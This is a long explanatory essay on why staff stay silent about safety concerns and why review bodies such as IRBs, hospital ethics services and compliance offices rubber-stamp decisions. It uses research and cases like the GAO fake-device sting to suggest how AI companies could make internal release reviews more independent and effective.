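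Advertising the reporting channel won't help here, and it may do harm if it draws in reports that go nowhere. An article in the Journal of Accountancy describes research showing that fraud-reporting programs can make employees less willing to report, depending on how companies run them. People need evidence that speaking up has led to something. The San Diego committee began surveying staff after each consultation and training its consultants to give specific recommendations, because some respondents had complained of vague advice.

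An AI company could tell each reporter what the reviewers checked, what they decided and why, and could regularly show all staff a few anonymized cases. These should include some in which a concern changed a release. If there are no such cases, the company has a problem with its reviewers or its decision-makers, and encouraging more reports won't solve it.

### Deferring to rank

Any member of a San Diego medical team could request an ethics consultation without the attending physician's consent. Some nurses still gave the physician's likely disagreement as a reason not to, and others wrote that a request was outside their "scope of practice" or that they had followed the chain of command. Some may have been afraid, but a nurse can also stay silent because she believes the decision belongs to the doctor, and a promise of protection from retaliation won't change her mind.

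Permission to go over the doctor's head won't solve this by itself either, since the nurses in San Diego had it. A better remedy is to make it easier for the junior person to start the conversation, or to have someone else start it. Relias Media's *'Mere Presence' of Ethicist Can Encourage Nursing Participation* reports the view that an ethicist's mere presence on a ward can start conversations that nobody would have requested. At the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, nurses from the ethics committee and the ethics service hold their own ethics rounds in wards and clinics.

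An AI company could have a safety reviewer attend the testing team's meetings and ask each person, including the most junior, what the tests could have missed. The company could also make some reviews automatic. If every session too long for the monitor to read in full went to a reviewer, an engineer wouldn't have to decide whether she was entitled to question the head of testing.

People disagree about how open a request should be. Bosompim and colleagues hold that the attending physician should know about a consultation and who asked for it, unless there is a compelling safety reason to keep the requester anonymous. The physician has facts that the consultants need and may be able to resolve the matter at once. But the people least likely to call are those who expect the physician to object, and a rule that normally gives the physician their names is another reason for them to keep quiet.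 An AI company faces the same trade-off when it tells staff to try their manager first.

### Fear

Fear of retaliation seems an obvious reason for people to stay silent. Danis and colleagues (2008) tested this idea with nurses and social workers in four American states in *Does fear of retaliation deter requests for ethics consultation?* Of the 602 who had access to an ethics consultation service, 30.2% had no experience of retaliation but considered it a realistic fear. Another 9.1% had seen it happen to colleagues, and 2.8% had experienced it themselves. About half did not see it as a problem.

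Yet the researchers found no association between fear and whether or how often people requested a consultation. That surprising result is weaker than it sounds because the estimate is imprecise. The odds ratio for requesting a consultation was 0.64, where 1 would mean that fear made no difference and a lower number means fewer requests. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 1.89, so the data are compatible with anything from a drop of more than three-quarters in the odds of a request to nearly double the odds.

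The most fearful people may also work in the most troubled departments and so have more reason to call, which would hide a deterrent effect of fear. The study gives good grounds to doubt that fear explains most of the silence in hospitals, but it doesn't show that fear is harmless.

Staff at AI companies may have more to lose by speaking up than a hospital nurse does. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers why they might censor themselves even when an outside reviewer asks them questions. Employees can all benefit from a model's release or a rise in the company's market value, so a person who delays a release may cost every colleague money. Employees may also worry that talking to outsiders would breach a confidentiality agreement. What happens to their colleagues can also deter them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner,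 Scorah and Koch, 2026) criticizes OpenAI for dismissing three safety researchers that autumn. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute, but colleagues who don't know the facts may conclude that they were dismissed for raising concerns.

People who stay silent out of fear need protection and anonymity they trust. Some also need clear information about what they are allowed to say. *Third-party compliance reviews* recommends that managers explain exactly what employees' confidentiality agreements cover and what employees are expected to tell reviewers. For example, an engineer who wrongly believes that her contract forbids her to answer a reviewer's question needs a clear letter from the legal department more than a hotline.

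### What staff at AI companies say

Evidence from AI companies is limited. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) reports from interviews that many current and former insiders didn't know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. Some suspected that a report would be ineffective, and others that it would make their working lives harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." Three of the four causes appear in these interviews. But AIWI doesn't say how many interviews there were, and people who talk to an organization that supports whistleblowers are probably more worried than their colleagues.

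A much more dramatic figure circulated in October 2026. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by a firm called Movchan Agency, in which 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity. The survey is weak evidence about safety because the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy. It also can't show that fear matters more than futility or ignorance, because it asked only about silence that felt risky.

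Deference and powerlessness are more prominent in a study by Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist who interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers could readily identify risks in their systems and name safeguards they wanted, but lacked the authority to introduce them. Deadlines and rewards for speed also hindered them, and raising concerns put them at a professional disadvantage. The interviews weren't specific to companies building the most advanced models, where safety staff may have more influence but deadlines are hardly looser.

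An anonymous survey designed by AIWI and Coventry University may provide better figures. It is for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers barriers to speaking up and the channels people use. AIWI plans to publish a report. Reaching those employees isn't easy, however. AIWI told Transformer that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over an earlier campaign aimed at staff.

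The companies could ask their own employees, but they would have to interpret the answers carefully. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026) studied a consulting firm where employees filled in a questionnaire and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favorable rating, an employee rated something favorably and then voiced a substantive concern about it. Even in the interviews, people softened their criticism and limited how much they disclosed. An engineer could likewise rate her company's reporting system four out of five on a staff survey without having told anyone about the monitor.

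## Why do review bodies approve almost everything?

Suppose the engineer does speak up, and the model's release goes to a committee for approval. If the committee behaves like an American institutional review board (IRB), it will almost certainly approve it. Chlebowski (1984) followed one teaching hospital's board for a year as it received 168 new research protocols. According to the National Academies Press' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, the board approved 28% without comment and 64% with comments, deferred 13 protocols and refused none. Researchers revised nine of the deferred protocols and got them approved, and dropped the other four, so the board eventually approved about 98%. Cleary (1987) asked political science departments about their protocols and counted 181 approvals, 22 of them after changes, and no refusals.

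A board can approve nearly everything for several reasons, some of them good. But figures like these can lead people to accuse it of rubber-stamping, an accusation that a nurse in the survey by Cederquist and colleagues also made against ethics consultants.

### Ninety-one items in one meeting

One reason is that reviewers have too much to read. *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform* (1998), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, drew on information from about 75 boards and visits to six large academic health centers. At the sites it studied, the number of new protocols had risen an average of 42% in five years. A recent meeting typically lasted two and a half hours and covered 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments to existing studies and 21 reports of harm to subjects. That left about 100 seconds for each of the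 91 items. Even if members had spent the whole meeting on the new studies, they would have had about eight minutes for each.

Many boards coped by having a few members read each protocol closely and summarize it for the rest. On some boards, the others discussed the study briefly or not at all unless one of those readers raised a concern. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it means that two people may in effect decide for a committee of fifteen. The nonscientist and the outsider, whom the rules require so that someone will ask different questions, may never see the parts of the protocol that would have prompted those questions. Board members also had little preparation. In a 1995 survey of 172 university boards, a quarter gave their members no training.

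Overwork can't be the whole explanation, because boards with light workloads have problems too. Brown (1998) warned in *Final Report on Low-Volume Institutional Review Boards* that boards with few studies may also raise fewer questions, because they are isolated and have little expertise. The 1998 findings also have limits. The inspector general's office did not audit individual boards or claim that widespread harm was occurring, and two professional associations thought some of its wording alarmist. The government was slow to act even on what it accepted. CancerNetwork reported that nearly two years later, the office found few of its recommended reforms in place.

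### Three boards and a device that didn't exist

Reviewers also depend on what applicants tell them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested how heavily they do, and Kutz (2009) presented the results to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

The investigators invented a medical device company whose only physical location was a mailbox. They wrote a protocol for testing a device to help women heal after surgery, and designed the device to resemble several of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) examples of a "significant risk" device. They kept parts of the protocol vague and forged a résumé and a medical license for the lead researcher.

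The investigators also invented an IRB and registered it with HHS through an online form. The fake company then named the fake board in its application for an "assurance," an institution's written promise to HHS to follow the rules on human subjects. HHS approved the application, and the company posted its assurance number on its website. The investigators then sent the protocol to three real, independent boards, which they picked because they asked for relatively little initial paperwork.

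The first board reviewed the study at a full meeting. The company had falsely told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The board didn't search the FDA's public database, which would have shown no such clearance, and it accepted the claim as a reason not to assess the risk further. The protocol mentioned animal tests, but the board didn't ask to see them. It did ask the company to rewrite the consent form so that someone with a fifth-grade education could read it, and the investigators rewrote it using medical information from the internet. The board approved the study unanimously, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe."

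The second board asked for the animal test results, which didn't exist. Its manager later said she had worried about infection and possibly sepsis. An employee called the protocol "awful" and "junk."

The third board asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions, and asked when and where the testing would take place. One member, who said he had 15 years' experience there, called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the board had voted unanimously to reject it. GAO withdrew the protocol from both boards because its investigators lacked the expertise to answer the boards' questions.

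All three boards dealt with the company only by email or fax, but only two asked for something the applicant would have had if its story were true. An AI company's reviewers could do the same by asking for fifty complete session records, with the monitor's output for each, before accepting a statement that "all sessions were monitored."

But even the two better boards didn't question the forged license or résumé. The boards and HHS each relied on checks that they assumed were done elsewhere. Representatives of one of the two boards said that the HHS assurance number had given the company credibility. At HHS, three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month without checking whether the information in them was true. Officials expected that a liar would probably get caught later, when applying for federal money. The first board relied on an FDA decision that nobody had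 made.

ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* named the first board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast said it had been wrong to trust its members' professional credentials. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported that Coast soon announced it would close.

Erica Heath, the president of another independent board, objected that GAO had looked for trouble at the low end of the industry. "Even then two of the three IRBs did not approve the study," she said in Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through*. She was right that three hand-picked boards can't show how often boards fail. But Coast, which did approve it, was an established board that appeared on more than 70 real assurances and had approved trials for major drug companies. Its file on the fake device also looked like the record of a proper review,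 with a full meeting, a conditional approval, a requested revision and a vote.

### What happens after approval

A board that approves a bad study may never find out. A companion report from the HHS Office of Inspector General, also titled *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), looked at how boards monitor the studies they have approved, which they must review again at least once a year. One board approved several annual reviews in the last 15 minutes of a meeting. A member of another board told the office that he looked through the annual summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died. If nobody had, he generally asked no questions.

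IRBs received many reports of harm but could do little with them. One board received an average of 200 a month. The reports seldom included the number of patients in the trial, so a member who read about a heart attack couldn't tell whether it was one among 50 people or one among 5,000. An official who reviewed two meetings counted 53 such reports, none of which had led to any change. Large trials often had expert committees and audit teams that understood the data, but these reported to the sponsors and researchers and hardly ever to the IRB.

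The boards rarely visited the research sites either. In an earlier study of medical devices, the inspector general's office found cause for concern at 11 of 20 research sites. Researchers had implanted one device in three times as many people as the board had approved. In another case, researchers continued for six weeks after the board suspended the project.

Some board members didn't want to look more closely. "We are not watchdogs," one said, and many feared that policing would damage the trust between boards and researchers. The inspector general's office took this concern seriously, since researchers who trust a board are presumably more willing to bring it their problems. *Should IRBs Monitor Research More Strictly* recounts that the bioethicist Arthur Caplan complained that boards spent too much time on "paper promises" and almost none on making sure that researchers kept them. He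 wanted boards to review only a random sample of protocols and use the time they saved for enforcement.

Reviewers can't learn which of their questions matter unless they hear about results. The officials whom the inspector general's office interviewed typically thought their boards were doing well, and almost always cited how few serious problems or complaints had reached them. An AI company can fairly easily do better, because it can usually observe its model after release. Six months later, someone could show the release committee the predictions in the safety file alongside what the model actually did.

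### Why yes is easier than no

Reviews also tend to come late. By the time a protocol reaches a board, the researcher has usually settled the design and may have won a grant and hired staff. A reviewer who would have asked for a different design earlier may now ask only for another sentence in the consent form. The release committee is in the same position if it meets ten days before the launch and rerunning the long sessions would take three weeks. An earlier review makes changes easier but gives the reviewers fewer results to look at, so a company probably needs both an early and a late review.

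Applicants want a quick answer, and some review boards compete to give one. Boards funded by applicants' fees have a further reason to please them. In 1998, independent boards often finished an initial review in little more than a week, while those at academic health centers rarely did so within a month. A fictitious board created by GAO advertised "Fast Approval!" One company sent it a protocol, asking it to approve an additional clinic as a site for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five other companies inquired.

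Saying no causes immediate trouble for a reviewer, because the applicant is often a colleague who will be disappointed and may argue. Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum (1978) interviewed more than 2,000 researchers and over 800 board members at 61 institutions. According to the National Academies Press, they found that people had a lower opinion of boards that often asked for information or changes.

A bad approval can bring a reviewer far more trouble than a refusal, as Coast discovered, but it usually brings none. Suppose a bad approval that comes to light brings fifty times as much trouble as a refusal, but only one in a hundred ever comes to light. The expected trouble from approving a bad proposal is then 50 × 1/100, or half the trouble of refusing it, so a reviewer who cared only about avoiding trouble would approve it.

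Reviewers can avoid a hard choice by approving a study and asking for edits. Asking for edits shows that somebody read the file, and it seldom makes an enemy. This may help explain the pattern Lidz and colleagues found in 104 reviews by 20 boards at 10 large medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the boards requested changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but half the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, which a board must do before it can approve a study.

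### Compliance on paper

Reviewers fail when they rubber-stamp, but sometimes they do their job and the rest of the organization carries on as before, like the researchers who continued for six weeks after a suspension. Organizational sociologists call this decoupling. A company adopts a formal program, with a code, a committee and perhaps a hotline, but keeps it separate from the decisions it is supposed to govern. In a closely related practice, symbolic compliance, a company meets a legal demand with visible structures that signal obedience, whether or not they change behavior.

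Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described how this happens in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). American civil rights law forbade discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices and written rules, which showed good faith while leaving managers a lot of freedom. She later argued that courts came to treat the existence of these offices and rules as evidence of compliance. This can happen without anyone being cynical; the offices' staff may be entirely sincere, and Edelman thought such offices could bring about real change.

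*Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (1999), a study of large American companies by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, found that outside pressure was associated with features of ethics programs that are easy to decouple from daily work, while top managers' commitment to ethics was associated with features that are integrated into it. A printed code of conduct, for example, is much easier to ignore than a rule that a manager can't receive a bonus until the safety team has closed its open questions. The data can't prove what caused what, but the pattern is plausible because outsiders can see a code or a committee more easily than a conversation about a launch date.

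IRB inspectors had the same difficulty. The FDA carried out just under 200 inspections of boards in 1997. Its inspectors checked attendance, minutes and whether consent forms contained the required elements, so Coast's minutes might well have passed. They did not check whether research subjects understood what they had signed.

Regulators have made little progress in measuring whether review boards work. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) still called for action to examine how effective the boards are. That October SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on protecting research subjects, answered that the best short-term approach was to use existing standards, such as inspections, accreditation and peer review. Inspectors of an AI company's safety committee could make the same mistake by counting its meetings. They would learn more by asking for the last three decisions that changed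 because of something the committee said.

### Two boards that both approve 95%

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove any of this. The American Association of University Professors cites a study for the National Institutes of Health in which boards rejected few proposals outright but approved fewer than 20% as submitted. Some weak proposals never reach a board, because researchers who expect hard questions fix the problems first or give up.

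Suppose two boards each receive 200 proposals, 180 sound and 20 dangerous. The careful board misses two of the dangerous ones and spots the other 18. It approves eight of those after the applicants fix them and refuses the other ten. The careless board barely reads anything and refuses 5% of proposals for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a missing signature, so on average it refuses nine sound proposals and one dangerous one.

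| | Careful board | Careless board |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 180 | 171 |
| Dangerous proposals repaired, then approved | 8 | 0 |
| Dangerous proposals approved as they were | 2 | 19 |
| Total approved | 190 of 200 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Expected catch from ten planted dangerous proposals | 9 | 0.5 |

The two boards have the same approval rate, although one approves almost ten times as many dangerous studies as the other. If researchers learned not to bring the careful board their ten hopeless proposals, it would approve all 190 it received and look laxer than the careless one. Counting revisions wouldn't help much either, because the careless board could ask every researcher to reword the consent form. Gray and colleagues found that boards often changed consent forms, but the new versions were on average no more readable or complete than the originals.

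The records of these two boards don't show which proposals were dangerous. A tester can tell the boards apart by planting proposals whose flaws are known in advance. Goldman and Katz (1982) tried this openly. They sent three protocols with serious ethical problems, flawed designs and incomplete consent forms to 32 university boards, of which 22 took part. A substantial number approved the flawed designs. The boards mostly objected to the consent forms, but they didn't consistently find the same faults in them. The chair of one board replied that judging scientific design wasn't a board's job, and people still disagree about that in practice. *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports on research by Michael Wilkes of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues, which found that boards carry out this duty inconsistently.

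Independent experts can also reread what a board has approved, though this is expensive. In the 1990s a presidential advisory committee on radiation experiments did this with 125 approved and federally funded protocols. It gave 68% of them one of the two best ratings for ethics, but had serious or fairly serious concerns about 14%, all of which exposed subjects to more than minimal risk. The committee judged from documents and may have missed reassurances that the boards had received in conversation. Still, 14% is a lot for studies that had already passed review, so careful revision probably explains only part of the high approval rate.

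Wider research doesn't settle how large that part is. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of American boards. Those studies contain a good deal about how boards are organized and how much their decisions vary, but very little about whether boards protect anyone. Abbott and Grady thought that data on the risks research subjects actually face would help. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies from around the world. None was a controlled trial of ethics review, and only seven studied the research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of decisions, but none of those defined the terms in a measurable way.

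### The complaint that boards block too much

Many researchers would be baffled by the charge of rubber-stamping, because in their experience boards interfere constantly. The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that regulators extended rules designed for medical experiments to interviews and other social research without good evidence that such research needed them. The law professor Carl Schneider goes further in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), arguing that the whole system does more harm than good because it delays or prevents research that could save lives. On this view, reviewers have an incentive to be too cautious, because people blame them when a subject dies in a study but not when patients die because a useful study was delayed.

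Green and colleagues (2006) wanted to carry out an observational study, designed to qualify for expedited review, at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs medical centers. According to the account that the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes, 10 sites gave it expedited review, 31 insisted on full review, one wrongly exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky. Twenty-three required sections in the consent form that didn't apply to the study. Applied Clinical Trials' *Frustration with IRB Bureaucracy & Despotism* (2011) describes another case, in which 12 boards reviewed a general brochure about the risks and benefits of joining a clinical trial. All 12 wanted changes, and one rejected it because it contained the word "hope."

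Anecdotes like these don't show how much useful research the system prevents. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (2012), a review of 52 studies, singles out multi-site research as the one area where review by several local boards is likely to be burdensome. It also notes that no national system collects evidence on the question. NIH has since adopted a policy of using a single board for multi-site studies.

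Defenders of the boards also point out that researchers can count the days they wait for approval, but it is hard to count the injuries that a review prevented. Penn Medicine notes that there has been little research on the system's benefits. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, at least 96% of researchers and at least 96% of board members agreed that review had protected subjects to some extent. But 43% of the biomedical researchers and 49% of the behavioral and social scientists also thought that boards made judgments they weren't qualified to make.

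Schneider's argument about incentives is a serious objection to the idea that a reviewer risks nothing by saying yes. Whether a reviewer approves a study probably depends on whom they fear more, the waiting applicant or the public that may later find out. A board can also give in to both pressures, delaying a harmless study over its wording and then approving a dangerous one whose forms are in order.

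Caseload also connects the two complaints. Each of the 31 centers that sent Green's study to full review spent part of a crowded meeting on a project that one experienced member could have handled alone, which left less time for riskier ones. An AI company would make the same mistake if it sent every minor update to the committee that also judges its most capable models.

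## What happens when reviewers depend on those they review?

Suppose an AI company could give the engineer's report about the monitor to either of two reviewers. One is the compliance officer who spent the spring advising the testing team. The other is a safety researcher who has never worked with that team but owns $2 million of the company's shares.

The officer has a role conflict, because her duty to help the team is now at odds with her duty to judge it. The researcher has a conflict of interest, which means she, or an institution she belongs to, has a stake in the outcome. If she expects a month's delay to lower the share price by 3%, recommending one would cost her $60,000 on paper.

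The officer and the researcher could both be honest and still get the answer wrong. The officer has listened to the team's reasoning for months and to the engineer's for ten minutes, and she may worry that the team will stop consulting her if she finds fault with it. The researcher may want a little more evidence before recommending a delay than before recommending a release, and she would probably call this being careful.

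A remedy for one conflict may not resolve the other. The researcher could sell her shares, but the officer may not own any. The company could give the officer's case to a colleague who never advised the team, but that colleague may own shares.

### Ethicists on the hospital's payroll

The *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* (2014), from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), makes the same distinction. Its example of a conflict of interest is a consultant who hesitates to disagree with someone powerful at the hospital because she wants to keep her job. It calls role conflicts "conflicts of obligation," and its example is a consultant who also directs an intensive care unit and feels pressure in that job to shorten patients' stays.

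An ethicist who also worked in risk management, the hospital office that tries to limit lawsuits and other losses, would have a similar problem, though the code doesn't mention that office. Suppose a family wants to continue a treatment that the doctors consider futile. An ethicist should ask what the patient would have wanted, while a risk manager would also ask who is likely to sue. If those questions lead to different answers, the family can't tell which one shaped the advice.

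ASBH asks consultants to avoid conflicts of interest, recuse themselves or disclose the conflict. A service with several consultants can assign cases so that no one reviews their own department. Some consultants tell families at the outset that the hospital pays them. Consultants should also disclose whom they report to and try to negotiate terms of service that minimize conflicts. They must not give a "stamp of approval" to practices they believe violate agreed ethical standards.

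Most of this relies on the consultant to police herself. Disclosure is honest, but it leaves a family to guess how far to discount the advice. Avoidance requires a second consultant, and a hospital that handles three consultations a year may not have one. The rule about stamps of approval has gaps, and *Clinical Ethics and Professional Integrity* (2023) urges the code's drafters to address them in a revision. An AI safety reviewer who invoked such a rule would also have fewer agreed standards to appeal to.

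### Board members with ties to industry

Researchers have measured conflicts of interest more thoroughly on institutional review boards (IRBs). In 2006, Eric Campbell, a health policy researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, and colleagues published a survey of IRB members at 100 academic institutions. In the previous year, 36% had had at least one financial tie to a company, such as research funding, consulting work or shares, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Financial ties found among clinical trials*. A third said their institution had no formal process for disclosing such ties, or that they didn't know of one.

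Yet ITN reported that 85.5% of the members believed industry ties did not inappropriately affect anyone's decisions. They may have been right. Campbell said that finding out would require a different method, starting from cases where something went wrong and tracing whether a relationship played a part. But the members' confidence isn't very reassuring, because a reviewer who demands slightly less evidence from a company she likes may not notice herself doing so.

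Campbell's team repeated the survey in 2014 with nearly 500 members at 115 medical schools and teaching hospitals. About a third still had industry ties, but fewer had the kinds the researchers considered problematic, according to MDedge's *IRB members and industry relationships*. The share paid for promotional speaking, for example, fell from 14% to 4%. Among members who had a conflict, the share who did not always disclose it fell from 45% to 20%, according to GAO's 2023 report on IRBs. Still, 32% of the conflicted members in the later survey did not always leave the room during discussion, and 25% voted, which federal rules forbid.

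For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of boards at 34 research institutions and found conflicts subtler than financial ties, which are fairly easy to define. A board member might want to help a friend or hold back a competitor. Some members had nothing to gain themselves, but their colleagues or university did. One co-chair compared a researcher's visit to the board to "a locker room," with the men chumming around, and wondered how well the members could protect subjects from people they knew.

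Another interviewee described a case in which the institution itself had a conflict of interest. Researchers at a university wanted to use employees' health records to find out whether lower-paid staff had the same access to care as higher-paid staff. The administration blocked the study, citing confidentiality. The interviewee thought the university was judging a study that could have embarrassed it. An AI company would be in the same position if its executives decided whether an internal team could study the harms of its best-selling product.

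Klitzman did not observe any board meetings, so the interviews show where conflicts arise and not how often they change a decision.

### Boards that sponsors pay

Some boards depend on applicants for their whole income. Independent IRBs, most of them commercial, belong to no hospital or university and charge for reviews. They make up only 2% of American boards, but GAO found that they conducted 48% of reviews of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by slowing research at universities. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, conducted about 92% of the independent boards' drug reviews that year, according to Mad in America's *Investigation Spotlights Rise of For-Profit Ethics Boards in Research*.

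A sponsor who dislikes a board's questions can take the next study elsewhere. Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a protocol, and to do so quickly, to satisfy a client. Some of the companies also advise sponsors on trial design, which adds a role conflict to the conflict of interest. Senator Warren's office (2023) argued that private equity had made the conflicts worse.

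Defenders reply that commercial boards are faster because they have better resources. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. Independent boards often meet several times a week and pay their members. University boards rely mostly on volunteers with other jobs, and some spend time improving a study's design as well as checking whether it could harm anyone. One expert told GAO that the staff of boards backed by private equity were well trained, which led to high trust in their reviews.

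University boards also face commercial pressure. One official told Klitzman that a quick turnaround brings a hospital more drug company research. Almost all of Klitzman's interviewees thought commercial boards had financial conflicts, but they served on the local boards that were losing work to the commercial ones.

The evidence supports the claim that commercial boards are faster. Nobody has shown whether they protect research subjects any less well, because the responsible federal agencies have never assessed how well any kind of board does this. Coast, which approved GAO's fake device, was commercial, but so were the two boards that asked for the missing evidence.

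Federal regulations don't require boards to manage the organization's own conflicts of interest, but ten of the 11 boards in GAO's sample had procedures for doing so. Some independent boards forbid members to own shares in the company that runs the board. Some keep sales staff out of meetings and financial information away from members. Universities may bar the officials who raise research money from sitting on the board. Some experts told GAO there was no evidence that the practices it examined lead to more ethical decisions. These practices take little effort, though, and an AI company could copy one of them by keeping whoever is responsible for meeting the launch target out of the room while reviewers deliberate.

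### Should compliance report to the general counsel?

A compliance officer can't escape role conflict entirely. In its 2023 general guidance for health care companies, the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) said the officer should both "identify and raise compliance risks and advise on how to mitigate risks," as quoted in Corporate Compliance Insights' *OIG Compliance Program Guidance*. Combining the two roles is useful because managers consult an adviser while they can still change their plans, whereas an officer who only investigates may hear about a problem too late. The company should ask someone else to investigate matters on which the officer advised.

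People disagree much more about whether the compliance officer should report to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. The main argument against it is that the general counsel's job is to defend the company. *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* (2023) attributes this view to the Justice Department and the OIG. They see the company's lawyer as an advocate, and don't expect her to gather facts independently and volunteer violations to the authorities. They have also often met lawyers who tried to avoid full disclosure by invoking privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. Seton Hall Law's *Compliance Within Life Sciences* suggests that the jobs of compliance officer and general counsel are growing further apart.

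The case for having compliance officers report to the general counsel is mostly about influence. *Managing the GC Compliance Officer Relationship* describes a general counsel who guards the company's reputation, advises on ethics as well as the letter of the law, can push back against executives, and serves as a bridge to the board on legal risk. A compliance officer who reports to a chief executive too busy to see her may achieve less than one who reports to a respected lawyer. But this benefit depends on who the general counsel is. NAVEX's *From Healthcare Sector, a Big Push for CCO Autonomy* raises the question of what happens to a compliance officer who gets on well with the general counsel when a new one arrives next year.

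HHS OIG has long favored separating compliance from the legal department, but its *General Compliance Program Guidance* is voluntary, so a company may keep its lawyer in charge of compliance. Separation does not remove the pressure to launch, however. An AI company's chief executive may want a release even more than the general counsel does, so a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive also needs her own access to the board.

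### Terms for a company in trouble

The OIG can insist on separation when it negotiates a corporate integrity agreement, a contract in which a company settling with the government promises to run its compliance program in a particular way. Maida and Yates's *Degrees of Separation* (2024) notes that these agreements often require a compliance officer who is independent of both the general counsel and the chief financial officer. HHS OIG's *CRHS Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2015), with a hospital system, included this requirement.

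A recent example is HHS OIG's five-year *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with Modern Nuclear. The compliance officer must report to the chief executive or the board, and can go to the board at any time. She cannot lead or report to the legal or finance departments, or give the company legal or financial advice. She also cannot be responsible, even indirectly, for patient care, billing or contracting, the activities she is most likely to have to check. If the company changes her duties, it must tell the OIG within five days.

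At least one director must be independent of the company. The board must review the program every quarter, for example by meeting the compliance officer without executives or lawyers present. Each year, every director must sign a resolution that the program is effective, or the board must explain in writing why it can't adopt one. Having to sign gives each director a personal reason to ask the officer awkward questions.

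Even under these terms, the same officer advises executives, develops the compliance policies and monitors whether they work. The HHS OIG agreement addresses this by requiring the board to hire an outside expert to review the program in the first and fourth years. The expert must have no relationship with the company that would make a reasonable person doubt the review, and the board must respond to the recommendations with a plan. The OIG can move to exclude the company from federal health programs if it seriously breaches the agreement. These terms show what an experienced regulator thinks a company needs after it has got into trouble, but they don't prove that the arrangement prevents misconduct.

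The Justice Department is more flexible and doesn't prescribe a reporting line. Its guidance for prosecutors dates from September 2024 and was still in use in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*. Prosecutors ask where compliance sits in the company, whether its head has other roles, and why the company chose that structure. To establish whether the compliance staff have real power, they also ask how the staff's pay and rank compare with those of other departments, how many of them leave, who reviews their performance, and whether executives have refused their requests for resources.

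In 2024, the Justice Department added questions to its corporate compliance guidance about whether a company puts the same resources and technology into compliance as into its business. An official explained the change in a speech published in *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. An AI company could ask how much computing power its safety reviewers can use without the product team's permission.

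### What insulation costs

A separate reporting line protects reviewers from the people they review, but makes it harder for them to learn what is happening. A compliance officer who leaves the testing team's weekly meeting will no longer hear about the monitor informally. A reasonable compromise is to let her keep working beside the team while someone outside it sets her pay and her dismissal requires the board's consent.

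A budget that executives can't cut at will matters most just before a release, when reviewers may need to pay for three weeks of extra tests. But a fixed sum set in January may be far too small for a model that appears in June. The board could instead set a minimum, let the reviewers ask for more, and require a written reason for every refusal.

Fixed terms can make reviewers more independent in two ways. If nobody can dismiss a reviewer for four years, she has less to fear from an unpopular finding, and if she has to leave after that, she has less time to grow attached to the company. Evan DeRenzo, a hospital ethicist who once advised Johnson & Johnson, makes the second point in an editorial in the Journal of Hospital Ethics (2026), favoring ethicists working in industry but suggesting that perhaps they shouldn't stay long, "for fear of developing golden handcuffs." However, fixed terms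 also mean that the company loses people just as they have learned how its systems fail, and a reviewer near the end of her term may start to please whoever could give her the next job. If the term is renewable, she has the same reason to please whoever renews it.

Pay is a harder problem at an AI company than at a hospital, because so much of it may come as shares. A company can easily avoid giving reviewers a launch bonus, but a reviewer with a large shareholding still gains from a launch. A company that paid reviewers only in cash might struggle to hire researchers who could get shares elsewhere. It could offer reviewers more cash, or have them sell their shares on a fixed schedule they can't change. A bonus for blocking releases would be a mistake, since it would bias reviewers the other way. The company can also change the incentives of the people under review. The U.S. Department of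 Justice asks whether companies defer bonuses, or take them back, when executives break the rules.

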